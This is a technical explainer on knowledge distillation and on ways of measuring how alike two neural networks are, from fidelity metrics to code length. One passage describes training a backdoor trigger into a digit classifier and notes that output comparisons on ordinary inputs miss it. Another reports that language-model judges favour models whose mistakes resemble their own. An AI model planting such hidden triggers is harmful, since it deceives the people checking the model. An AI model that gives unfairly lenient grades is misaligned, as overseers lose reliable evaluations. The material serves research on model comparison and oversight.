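# Training one neural network to imitate another as a measure of how similar they are

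## How one network is trained to imitate another

One way to investigate whether two neural networks are alike is to measure how quickly one learns to imitate the other. The experimenter records the outputs of a trained network, the teacher, on a set of inputs, then trains a second network, the student, to reproduce them. The imitation cost is the amount of data, training steps or computation the student needs to come within a stated distance of the teacher. A low imitation cost might mean that the two networks are alike, but it might also mean only that the teacher does something simple, that the training method is good, or that the chosen inputs were easy.

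Engineers have trained models in this way for two decades, mostly to make them smaller and faster. The best classifiers of the early 2000s were often ensembles, collections of hundreds or thousands of models whose answers are pooled. In *Model compression*, Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) pointed out that ensembles took too much storage and running time for a search engine, a handheld organiser or a hearing aid, and instead trained one small model on the ensemble's outputs. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the technique its present name, distillation, and its usual form. In one of their tests, a single speech-recognition network kept more than 80% of the improvement in accuracy, measured on short slices of audio, that came from using an ensemble of ten. Ba and Caruana (2014) trained shallow networks, which have few layers,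 to mimic deep ones. *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016) repeated their experiments on small photographs to find out whether a shallow network could be as accurate as a deep one with the same number of weights, not to produce small or fast models. It therefore used imitation to study what a kind of network can do, but not to measure how similar two particular networks are.

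### Weights, logits and probabilities

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each of its layers takes a list of numbers, combines them according to the layer's weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. Training starts with initial weights, usually random, and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a single number that grows as the network's outputs get worse. Gradient descent calculates how changing each weight slightly would affect the loss, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. A training run consists of thousands of these steps, each using a small batch of examples.

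Hinton and colleagues preferred to think of a trained network's knowledge as its mapping from inputs to outputs, rather than as its weights. On that view, a student can have fewer layers than its teacher, or a different design, and still be a good copy. They thought the habit of equating knowledge with weights had held research back, because it makes it hard to see how a model could change its form and keep its knowledge.

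For a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Write $v_i$ for the teacher's logit for class $i$. The teacher's probability for that class is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution. It never changes the order of the classes, only how far apart their probabilities stand. The student has logits $z_i$ of its own, and the same formula turns them into probabilities $q_i$.

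### The distillation loss

An ordinary training set pairs each input with a hard label, which puts probability 1 on the correct class and 0 on all others. A teacher can supply a soft label instead, its whole probability distribution. The usual distillation loss has a term for each:

$$L = \alpha\, H(y, q) + (1-\alpha)\, T^2\, H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big), \qquad H(a,b) = -\sum_i a_i \log b_i$$

Here $y$ is the hard label, the superscript marks probabilities at temperature $T$, and $H(a, b)$ is the cross-entropy, which for a fixed $a$ is smallest when $b$ equals $a$. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the student learns from the true answers and how much from the teacher. The formula follows *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021), which attaches $\alpha$ to the hard-label term. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*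 (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) attaches it to the teacher's term, so a value of 0.9 puts most of the weight on the true answers in the first paper and on the teacher in the second.

Giving the true labels some weight helps in compression, because a small student cannot match the teacher exactly, and where it differs from the teacher it is better for it to be correct. But this weight makes similarity harder to measure, because a student that also learns from the true labels will come to resemble any accurate teacher, and part of that resemblance will not come from imitation. Stanton and colleagues set the weight, $\alpha$, to zero in their main experiments for this reason.

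An example with three classes shows what the soft label adds. Hinton and colleagues remark that a picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that this mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. Suppose a teacher gives such a picture logits of 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot (the numbers are invented).

| | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
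|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logits | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft label, $T=1$ | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.00005 |
| Soft label, $T=4$ | 0.766 | 0.171 | 0.063 |

Suppose a student gives the car the right logit but swaps the other two, so that its logits are 10, 0 and 4. Its loss against the hard label is the same as a perfect copy's. Against the soft label at $T=1$, the swap raises the loss by only about 0.01, because both of the probabilities involved are close to zero. At $T=4$ it raises the loss by 0.11, eleven times as much, even before the factor $T^2$ is applied. The higher temperature therefore makes the ranking of the wrong answers matter more in training. A soft label can also show that an input is a borderline case. As *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains, an image for which several classes get high probability probably lies near the teacher's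 boundary between them.

The factor $T^2$ keeps the balance between the two terms of the loss roughly constant when the temperature changes. Without it, the derivative of the teacher's term with respect to the student's logit $z_i$ is $(q_i - p_i)/T$. When $T$ is large compared with the logits, and both sets of logits average zero, this is roughly $(z_i - v_i)/(NT^2)$ for $N$ classes. Under the same approximation, distillation at high temperature amounts to minimising the squared difference between the two sets of logits, as Caruana and his collaborators had done earlier.

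At low temperatures, the student barely has to match the teacher's very negative logits. These logits may be noise, or they may carry information about how the teacher generalises. Hinton and colleagues found that the effect of temperature depended on the student's size. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, students with 300 or more units in each of two hidden layers did about equally well at every temperature above 8, while a student with 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4. When imitation is used to measure similarity, temperature is therefore part of the task, because results at $T=1$ and $T=20$ measure how hard it is to copy different aspects of the same teacher.

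Soft labels can teach a student to recognize a class it has never seen, which no number of hard labels for the other classes could do. In one MNIST experiment, the student was trained without any images of a 3. It had only the teacher's soft labels for the other nine digits, which gave some 2s, for instance, a slightly higher probability of being a 3 than others. The student at first misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its bias for 3, a single number added to that class's score, was far too low. After the experimenters raised the bias, the student classified 98.6% of the threes correctly. They chose the new value using test performance, so this figure is somewhat optimistic.

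### Three kinds of access to a teacher

The experiment just described needs the teacher's probabilities, which are not always available. With the least access, an experimenter gets only the top answer or, from a language model, only its text. Anyone who queries a closed commercial model through an API, the interface programs use to send it requests, has this level of access. With more access, the experimenter gets the full probabilities or the logits and can use the loss above unchanged. With full access, the experimenter also gets the teacher's internal activations, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers.

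The student can then train to match those activations as well. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to FitNets, which gave the student "hints" from the teacher's middle layers. The loss compares $\Phi_s(F_s)$ with $\Phi_t(F_t)$, where $F_s$ and $F_t$ are the student's and teacher's activations, and the functions $\Phi_s$ and $\Phi_t$ convert them to a common size. Matching activations is stricter than matching behaviour, because a student could give the same answer as its teacher to every input without matching its activations.

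Papers divide these cases into "black-box" and "white-box" distillation, but they define the terms differently. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) and *ALRA* (2026), black-box means that only the teacher's text is available. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term for a student that learns from the teacher's output logits, which would be white-box under the other two papers' definition.

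How hard it is for the same student to imitate the same teacher depends on the student's access to the teacher. Hinton and colleagues note that soft labels with a good spread of probability carry much more information per example than hard labels, so a student can often learn from much less data. Two measurements of imitation difficulty are comparable only if the students had the same kind of access.

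### Systems that write or act in sequence

A classifier gives one answer and is done. A language model writes a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and an agent, a system that acts in some environment, takes one action after another, each of which affects the situation it meets next. The simplest way to imitate such a system is behavioural cloning: record what the teacher did in each situation, then train the student to give that choice a high probability in the same situation. If $s_k$ is the situation at step $k$ and $a_k$ the teacher's choice, the loss is

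$$-\sum_k \log q(a_k \mid s_k)$$

For a language model, $s_k$ is the prompt plus the text written so far, and choosing the next token is a classification over the vocabulary. Behavioural cloning is therefore distillation with hard labels, applied at every step. Unlike in the image case, a language model usually samples its next token from its own probabilities, so over many samples the hard labels average to the soft label at $T=1$. A student trained only on text therefore has the same target as one trained on probabilities, but with a noisier signal.

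*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) distinguishes two routes: matching the teacher's distribution token by token, and fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) on sequences that the teacher generated. The first route requires teacher and student to share a vocabulary, and it is unavailable for many commercial agents because they expose only text. In some versions, the student writes the opening of a text and the teacher scores the continuation. This helps because a student working alone soon encounters situations created by its own small errors.

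*When Agents Look the Same* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, on records of 200 task runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which included its tool use as well as its words. On one of the paper's measures of tool use, the student's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. The drop in similarity to R1 makes it less likely that the student had merely become more like capable agents in general.

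### Fidelity is not accuracy

How close is the copy? Stanton and colleagues use two measures, both averaged over a set of $n$ inputs. Agreement is the share of inputs on which teacher and student give the same top answer:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_i p_i(x_m) = \arg\max_i q_i(x_m)\}$$

The other is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, which for a single input is

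$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i\,(\log p_i - \log q_i)$$

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The student that confused trucks with carrots agrees fully with its teacher on that picture, but has a KL divergence of about 0.01 at $T=1$. The measure is not symmetric. This direction, which *KDFP* (2026) labels "forward", penalises a student most for giving almost no probability to an answer that has high probability under the teacher. Some methods for language models minimise the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which penalises the student for favouring answers that have low probability under the teacher.

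The cross-entropy in the loss equals the KL divergence plus the teacher's entropy, which measures how spread out the teacher's distribution is. The student's weights don't affect this entropy, so training on either quantity gives the same result. But the two differ as measures of how much the student has yet to copy. A perfect copy of the teacher in the table would have a KL divergence of zero but a cross-entropy of 0.68 at $T=4$, and cross-entropy would make a teacher look harder to imitate just because its distribution was more spread out.

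Agreement and KL divergence both measure fidelity, which is how closely the student matches the teacher, whereas accuracy measures how closely the student matches the correct answers. A student that is more accurate than its teacher has not copied it faithfully. Good accuracy also doesn't show that a student copied much from its teacher. Stanton and colleagues found students that differed considerably from their teachers despite having the capacity to match them, and Mason-Williams and colleagues often found only marginal gains in similarity over controls.

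A small network's accuracy is easy to confuse with how closely it imitates its teacher, as results on MNIST show. The teacher of Hinton and colleagues made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when it trained on hard labels alone and 74 when it also matched the teacher's soft labels. But even if the network trained on hard labels alone never erred on the same image as the teacher, the two would agree on 97.9% of the test set, although the small network learned nothing from the teacher. Two accurate networks can therefore agree on most images without either imitating the other.

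To guard against this, Stanton and colleagues train a second student by the same procedure but from an independent teacher. If both students match the first teacher equally well, the match reflects the networks all being good classifiers. The first student's match counts as fidelity only to the extent that it exceeds the second student's.

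## What functional similarity means, and how it differs from training effort

Fidelity compares a student with its teacher, but the same arithmetic works for any two networks, even if neither has ever trained on the other's outputs. The general quantity is functional similarity, the closeness of two models' outputs over a stated distribution of inputs. Let $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ be the outputs of two models on an input $x$, and let $d$ be a distance between outputs. The output difference between the models is the average distance over inputs from a distribution $D$:

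$$\Delta_D(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[d(f(x), g(x))\big]$$

If $d$ is 0 when the two top answers match and 1 when they don't, then $\Delta_D$ is the disagreement, which is one minus the agreement. $d$ can also be the KL divergence.

The choice of $D$ can decide the result. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the field, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) warn that two models may look alike only because the test inputs are easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to amplify their differences. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) give an extreme case in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*. They trained a network to read house numbers from photographs, then trained it further on data in which 10% of the images had a small black diamond in one corner and the label 9, whatever digit they showed. This gave the network a backdoor, a behaviour that appears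 only when a particular trigger is present. Comparing outputs on ordinary photographs did not reveal the change, because none of them had a diamond.

As a remedy, they propose a measure that needs no data, but it works only for networks that use multiplication in place of the usual activation functions. It uses the weights alone to compute how well two such networks' outputs would align, on average, over random Gaussian inputs. A score of 1 guarantees that the two functions are the same on every input, up to a positive factor. But a score of 0.9 still depends on the choice of Gaussian inputs, which look nothing like house numbers.

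### Outputs, activations and mechanisms

Representational similarity is how close two models' internal activations are after allowing for a stated class of transformations. The transformations are needed because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Two networks could have the same neurons in a different order, and they would look different if their activations were compared directly. Some researchers allow only reordering, others also allow rotations, and others allow any linear map that a later layer could undo. Klabunde and colleagues report the objection that, under this last choice, almost any two sets of activations count as equivalent if a layer has more neurons than the test has inputs. Outputs can be compared directly, because the third output of a classifier, for example, stands for the same class in both models.

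If two networks' outputs differ, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the difference comes from the last layer alone. However, networks with different activations can still produce the same outputs. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved for simple linear networks that outputs can be similar without similar activations, and vice versa.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) reaches an apparently opposite conclusion, that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, mostly because it defines functional similarity differently. In the paper, two sets of activations are functionally similar for a task if each contains all the information about the correct answer that the other does. This definition compares what the best possible final layers could extract,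 rather than what the networks' actual final layers output. The paper also gives a version of the definition for a limited family of predictors, under which two sets of activations may be different for linear predictors but similar for more flexible ones.

Two networks have similar mechanisms when they reach their answers through similar steps. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat two descriptions of a mechanism as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. For one test, they built 600 networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, but they used six different algorithms, some of which sorted the list while others looked for duplicates.

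### Five ways to compare outputs

The survey by Klabunde and colleagues sorts measures of functional similarity into five families.

| Family | What the experimenter compares | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Overall scores, such as accuracy | Answers and a marking key |
| Hard predictions | Top answers, input by input | Answers |
| Soft predictions | Probabilities, input by input | Probabilities |
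| Gradients and adversarial examples | How outputs respond to small changes in the input | Usually the weights, often a marking key |
| Stitching | Accuracy of a hybrid of the two networks | The weights and usually a marking key |

Comparing overall performance is the crudest of these, since two models with 90% accuracy may err on entirely different inputs. Hard predictions reveal that, but they ignore confidence. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two models with probabilities of (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) disagree on the top answer although they are almost identical, while (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) agree although they are far apart. A common soft measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. It averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint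 $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

It comes to 0.0002 for the pair that disagrees and 0.19 for the pair that agrees, more than 900 times as much.

Adversarial examples are inputs with small alterations that make a network err. If two networks are alike, an alteration that fools one should often fool the other, so this family of measures tests behaviour just outside the ordinary data. Stitching joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small connecting layer, which the experimenter trains with everything else fixed. If the hybrid works about as well as the second network, the first network's activations contain the information the second network's late layers need. The result depends partly on the connecting layer's design and on chance in its training, so stitching mixes a little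 training effort into a measure of similarity.

### How accuracy forces agreement

The earlier MNIST example, in which two accurate networks had to agree on most images, follows a general rule. If two models have accuracies $a$ and $b$, both are right on at least $a + b - 1$ of the inputs. They disagree wherever exactly one is right, which happens on at least $|a-b|$ of the inputs. Therefore

$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; \text{agreement} \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|$$

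Stanton and colleagues give the example of three models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The second and third must agree on at least 70% of inputs, while the first and third can agree on at most 60%, even though all three were trained independently.

Klabunde and colleagues describe one correction, which reports where the disagreement lies between the minimum and maximum that the models' accuracies allow. For the models with 75% and 95% accuracy, these limits are 20% and 30%. If their errors were independent, the two would disagree on about 28% of inputs, four-fifths of the way along the range. Independent errors would put another pair at a different point in its range, so the rescaled figure does not show whether two models are more alike than expected by chance.

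Cohen's kappa, originally a measure of agreement between human raters, does correct for chance. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the maximum possible difference. But it calculates chance agreement from how often each model gives each answer, without accounting for how often each is right. Suppose two models have 90% accuracy on ten equally common classes, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes. They agree on 81% of inputs, while the agreement expected by chance is only 10%. Kappa is therefore 0.79 out of 1, even though the models are similar only in their accuracy.

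Error consistency, a measure from work comparing image classifiers with people, corrects for this by using the two models' accuracies to calculate how much agreement to expect by chance. It counts the models as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong. The pair just described scores zero. Goel and colleagues object that the measure ignores probabilities and treats two different wrong answers as a match, so two models that are always wrong get a perfect score however much their answers differ.

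Their replacement is Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). For $n$ multiple-choice questions, where question $x$ has $m(x)$ options and the two models give option $i$ probabilities $p_i(x)$ and $q_i(x)$, the formula is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}} - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1 - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\mathrm{obs}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \sum_i p_i(x)\, q_i(x)$$

$$c_{\mathrm{exp}} = \bar p\,\bar q + (1-\bar p)(1-\bar q)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \frac{1}{m(x)-1}$$

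where $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The observed agreement, $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$, is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement, $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$, has one part for both being right by chance and another for both landing on the same wrong option. CAPA lies between −1 and 1, and zero means that the models agree as much as independent models of the same accuracy would.

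Suppose two models answer four-option questions with complete confidence and agree on 80% of them. Their CAPA is 0.42 if each is right 80% of the time, but −0.07 if each is right 90% of the time. The second value is negative because 80% is the lowest agreement possible at that accuracy, which means the two never err on the same question.

CAPA, however, measures shared patterns of mistakes rather than fidelity. Suppose a model gives the correct option of every four-option question a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. An exact copy has a KL divergence of zero from it, but because the model's mistakes have no pattern, their CAPA is also zero. The observed and expected agreement are both 0.52. The formula also treats every question as equally hard, so if some questions are hard for all models, two unrelated models can score above zero. The second student that Stanton and colleagues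 train from an independent teacher guards against this, because both students get the same hard questions.

Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 language models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers, so that distillation within a company wouldn't distort the result. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. They also found that language models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy.

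In a third experiment, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned strong language models on the answers of weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The student's accuracy improved more when its mistakes had been less like its teacher's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, although it shrank to −0.35 after they controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models. Because the experiment measured accuracy on the task, it doesn't show how much training it takes to copy a dissimilar teacher. Two thought experiments show that the difference in outputs alone isn't enough to work that out either.

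### A classifier with renamed labels

Suppose a copy $g$ of a trained classifier $f$ shifts every label by one place, so that $g$ outputs "class 2" whenever $f$ outputs "class 1", and the last class becomes the first. The two never agree. In the earlier BMW example, $g$ assigns a probability of 0.9975 to "garbage truck". The KL divergence from $f$ to $g$ is about 10, compared with 0.01 for the student that only confused garbage trucks with carrots.

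Yet $f$ is very easy to turn into $g$. The last layer computes every class's logit from the same activations, using one row of weights and one bias per class. Moving each row and its bias down one place produces $g$ exactly, without changing any other layer. Somebody who knows that the labels have shifted in a cycle can work out the size of the shift from a single example. Gradient descent takes longer, but if it trains only the last layer, there are no false minima to get stuck in.

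This is a simple case of a possibility Braun and colleagues describe, where a network's function changes entirely in its later layers while its earlier representations stay fixed. The activations just before the last layer are identical, so they are functionally similar for every task under Almudévar and Ortega's definition.

Output difference might be a better guide to training effort if it ignored the names of the classes, but it would then treat a model that is certain of "car" as equivalent to one that is certain of "carrot". Klabunde and colleagues note this problem in measures that ignore the order of the outputs. Anyone who uses the classifier needs cars to be called cars, so for that purpose an agreement of zero is the right result.

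The effort also depends on the student's initial weights. A student with random initial weights is not biased toward any class, so it needs the same effort on average to learn $g$ as to learn $f$. Only a student that starts from $f$, or close to it, can save effort by changing only its last layer.

### A classifier with a secret rule

Suppose $g$ gives the same answer as $f$ on 99.9% of inputs and the next class in the list on the rest. A pseudorandom function, a standard tool of cryptography, determines the exceptions. It takes an input and a secret key, perhaps 128 bits long, and returns a number from 0 to 999. When the number is 0, $g$ changes its answer. Without the key, no feasible computation can distinguish the function's outputs from truly random numbers.

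By output difference, $f$ and $g$ are nearly the same model. But a student that starts as an exact copy of $f$ and trains on a million of $g$'s answers will see about a thousand exceptions, and even if it memorises them all, they won't help it with a new input. If the exceptions were truly random, the student could do no better on new inputs than to answer as $f$ does, which is right 99.9% of the time. So if some feasible training method did noticeably better than this against $g$, it could be used to tell the pseudorandom function from a random one, which by assumption nobody can do. The argument holds even when the student chooses which inputs to ask about. It assumes that such functions exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. A later section covers the hardness theorems behind the argument.

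$g$ is hard to imitate even though it isn't complicated. Anyone with the key could write it as $f$ plus a short program, and anyone with access to its weights could copy them. A new network with $g$'s own architecture would fail in the same way if it had only examples to learn from, so the obstacle isn't a mismatch between student and teacher.

Like the secret rule, the backdoor in the house-number reader affects only rare inputs, and a student that never sees a black diamond can't learn it. But the diamond is a visible pattern, so a student can learn the backdoor once the distillation data include enough examples with the diamond, whereas no amount of data would let a student learn the secret rule.

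### Two separate questions

Imitation is easy in the first thought experiment even though the outputs differ as much as they can, while exact imitation is infeasible in the second even though the outputs hardly differ. The difference in outputs therefore can't be used as a measure of training effort, nor training effort as a measure of the difference in outputs.

The output difference $\Delta_D(f,g)$ is the average distance, measured by $d$, between the outputs of $f$ and $g$ on inputs drawn from a distribution $D$. Computing it doesn't involve training a student.

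Imitation cost answers another: how much data, training or computation does a given student need before its outputs come within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the teacher's, on average over $D$? Let $S_n$ be the student after it has used an amount $n$ of the chosen resource to imitate $g$. Then

$$C_\varepsilon(S \to g) = \min\{\,n : \mathbb{E}[\Delta_D(g, S_n)] \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

where the expectation averages over the random elements of training. This question has no definite answer until the experimenter also fixes the student's architecture and initial weights, the training method, the distillation data and the student's access to the teacher.

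The second definition uses output difference only to decide when to stop training. When the student starts as $f$, it needs no training if $\Delta_D(f,g)$ is already at most $\varepsilon$. With the secret rule and disagreement as the distance, the student therefore needs no training to meet a tolerance of 0.1%, but it cannot reach a tolerance of 0.05%.

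## How training effort can be defined as a distance

The training effort needed for imitation has a definite value only once an experimenter has fixed the student's architecture and initial weights, the distillation data, the loss, the optimiser, how much the optimiser is tuned, and how closely the student must match the teacher before training can stop.

The training recipe alone can change the measured effort. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, trained one design of image classifier in two ways on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. When they added altered copies of the photographs and a step that rescales the activations, the measured effort of learning the labels fell. Tuning also matters. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, ran 250 experiments per training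 method on most of their datasets, each with random values for the settings normally picked by hand, and kept the best results at each level of computation. If an experimenter makes 250 such attempts to imitate one teacher and ten to imitate another, the first will tend to look easier to imitate for that reason alone.

### Four ways to read a learning curve

Once these choices are made, training produces a learning curve, which shows how the student's distance from the teacher falls during training. There are at least four ways to turn the curve into a single number.

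| Reading | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Examples or steps to a threshold | The smallest $n$ at which the average distance is at most $\varepsilon$ | It has no value if the student never gets there |
| Computation to a threshold | The arithmetic operations used by that point | It rises with the student's size, even if a larger student needs fewer examples |
| Remaining error | The average distance after a fixed budget $B$ | It cannot separate students that have all finished learning |
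| Area under the curve | The sum of the distances at every step up to $B$ | It mixes slow learning with error that never goes away |

Changing the threshold can reverse a ranking. In *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) trained two copies of an image classifier on CIFAR-10. One had already been trained on a large collection of photographs, and the other on a version of CIFAR-10 with distorted colours. The copy that had seen distorted colours was ahead after 100 examples, with 71.9% accuracy against 58.9%, but behind after 10,000, with 84.6% against 91.8%. With a threshold of 70%, it ranks first because only it had reached that accuracy by 100 examples. With a threshold of 90%, the other copy ranks first because only that one reached it within 10,000 examples. These figures measure accuracy rather than fidelity, but two fidelity curves can cross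 in the same way.

The area can also show a difference that the remaining error does not. Bornschein and colleagues made colour images by overlaying three handwritten digits, one each in red, green and blue. The correct label was always the red digit. They trained some networks on the red channel alone and others on two or all three channels. After 100,000 examples, accuracy on new images did not clearly favour any type of network. But when they added up the loss on each example before the network trained on it, the red-only network's total was about 300 nats (roughly 430 bits) lower. Most of that gap arose in the first 2,000 examples, while the other networks were still learning to ignore the extra digits.

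### The cost of a teacher's answers in bits

The area under the curve has a natural unit if the distance is a log loss. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same list of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, but only the sender has the teacher's answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$. They also have identical copies of an untrained student and have agreed on every detail of how to train it, including the random numbers.

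For the first input, both of them calculate the student's probabilities for the possible answers. Coding theory provides a code in which an answer with probability $q$ takes $-\log_2 q$ bits, so an answer the student expects is cheap and a surprising one is expensive. The sender transmits the first answer in this code. The receiver decodes it, both train their students on it in the same way, and they move on to the second input. If $q_{i-1}$ is the student after it has trained on the first $i-1$ answers, the whole message takes

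$$L_{\mathrm{preq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 q_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

bits. This is the prequential code length. The prediction always comes before the update, so the student gets no credit for memorising an answer. The sum is also the negative logarithm of a product, the probability that the student, learning as it goes, assigns to the teacher's whole list of answers. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) writes the code length as a function of both the data and a learning algorithm, which includes the architecture, the optimiser and the way of choosing initial weights. The code length is therefore a property of a teacher and a student together.

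If a teacher with ten classes gives 1,000 answers, the two parties could encode them without any learning by using a uniform code, which gives each class a probability of one tenth and uses $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits per answer. The table compares this code with two invented students, each of which learns nothing at first and then learns all it ever will at once.

| | Answers at 3.32 bits | Remaining answers | Total |
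|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform code | 1,000 | none | 3,322 bits |
| Fast student | 100 | 900 at 0.5 bits | 782 bits |
| Slow student | 500 | 500 at 1 bit | 2,161 bits |

The slow student's total is higher both because it took longer to learn and because it was left with a larger error. To separate the two, Blier and Ollivier subtract from each total the number of bits needed to encode the same answers using the final trained student. The fast student ends at 0.5 bits per answer, or 500 bits for all 1,000, which leaves 282 bits for learning. The slow student needs 1,000 bits, which leaves 1,161. Blier and Ollivier interpret the remainder as the information that the student's trained weights contain about the data. The receiver ends up with the trained student even though nobody sent its weights, so the message must have contained whatever was needed to determine them. *Does Compression Imply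 Generalization?* (2026) proves a version of this claim: on average, the remainder is at least as large as the information needed to specify the trained weights to someone who already has the inputs.

Zhang and colleagues object that this subtraction fails when a student memorises its 1,000 training answers. Its final loss on them would be near zero, so all 782 bits would count as knowledge, including any that were noise. To avoid this, they measure loss on examples the trained network has not seen.

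The bits still needed to send each answer after learning may not be due to errors by the student. If the sender draws each answer at random from the teacher's probabilities, the expected number of bits per answer is the cross-entropy, which is the KL divergence plus the teacher's entropy. Even for a perfect copy, the entropy remains. If the teacher's entropy averages 0.5 bits, the fast student has become a perfect copy after 100 answers, and the bits still needed all come from the teacher's randomness. If the teacher always gives its top answer instead, the entropy is zero and the 0.5 bits come from the student's imperfect imitation. Anyone with access to the teacher's probabilities can subtract the entropy exactly, which leaves the area under the KL divergence curve.

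### Estimating the code length in practice

The definition requires training after every answer, which takes too much computation if the network starts from scratch each time. Blier and Ollivier instead split the data into blocks. They trained a network on all the blocks so far, used it to code the next block, then trained again. Because the student learns nothing within a block, this usually overestimates the code length. Bornschein and colleagues compared this method with continuous training, in which the network sees each new batch once and also revisits old examples. For a given amount of computation, a version of continuous training gave the shortest codes on all their datasets, except on the 100-class CIFAR-100 when computation was plentiful.

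Large networks also start slowly. With few examples, they can become confident in wrong answers, and encoding the correct label then takes more bits than it would under the uniform code. Blier and Ollivier's best network for CIFAR-10 beat the uniform code on new labels after 1,000 examples, but its running total of bits took 5,000 examples to catch up. A short test can therefore make a student look worse than one that has learned nothing.

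Part of the code length also comes from training an untrained student to imitate a fully trained teacher. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) compares the prequential estimate with a scheme in which the teacher changes over time, staying close to the student while guiding it towards the target. The prequential estimate was typically several times larger. It is therefore an upper limit on the information needed to specify the copy, and another way of teaching may give a considerably lower limit.

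### Random starts and trained starts

The student can start from random weights or from another trained network's weights. The same formula applies in both cases, but it measures something different in each.

When the student starts from random weights, the code length mostly measures how complex the teacher is. Blier and Ollivier's best network needed 4,100 bits to code the 60,000 training labels of MNIST, while their best on CIFAR-10 needed 45,300 bits for 50,000 labels, eleven times as much. They used correct labels rather than a teacher's answers, but an accurate teacher would give nearly the same answers. Imitating a digit classifier from random weights would therefore take far fewer bits than imitating a photograph classifier, but that difference wouldn't show whether any other network resembles either of them. Two teachers may even have exactly the same code length and give different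 answers to every input, as with the classifier in the last section whose labels had all moved by one place.

When the student starts as a trained network, the code length measures what the teacher has that the starting network lacks. Let $L(f \to g)$ be the code length of $g$'s answers when the student starts as $f$, and $L(R \to g)$ the code length when it starts with the same architecture as $f$ but random weights. Starting from $f$ saves $L(R \to g) - L(f \to g)$ bits. Zhang and colleagues use a difference of this form, which they call information transfer, but with correct labels in place of $g$'s answers. They calculated it over 5,000 examples for their smaller datasets.

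With only one example, the student makes its prediction before any training, so the code length measures only how much the outputs differ. As the number of examples grows, the code length increasingly reflects how quickly training corrects the student's errors. In the case of the classifier with the renamed labels, the original classifier gives "garbage truck" a probability of 0.0025 on the picture of a BMW, so the first renamed answer takes about 8.6 bits to encode, far more than a student with no knowledge of the task would need. But once training has moved the labels in the last layer, later answers take almost no bits.

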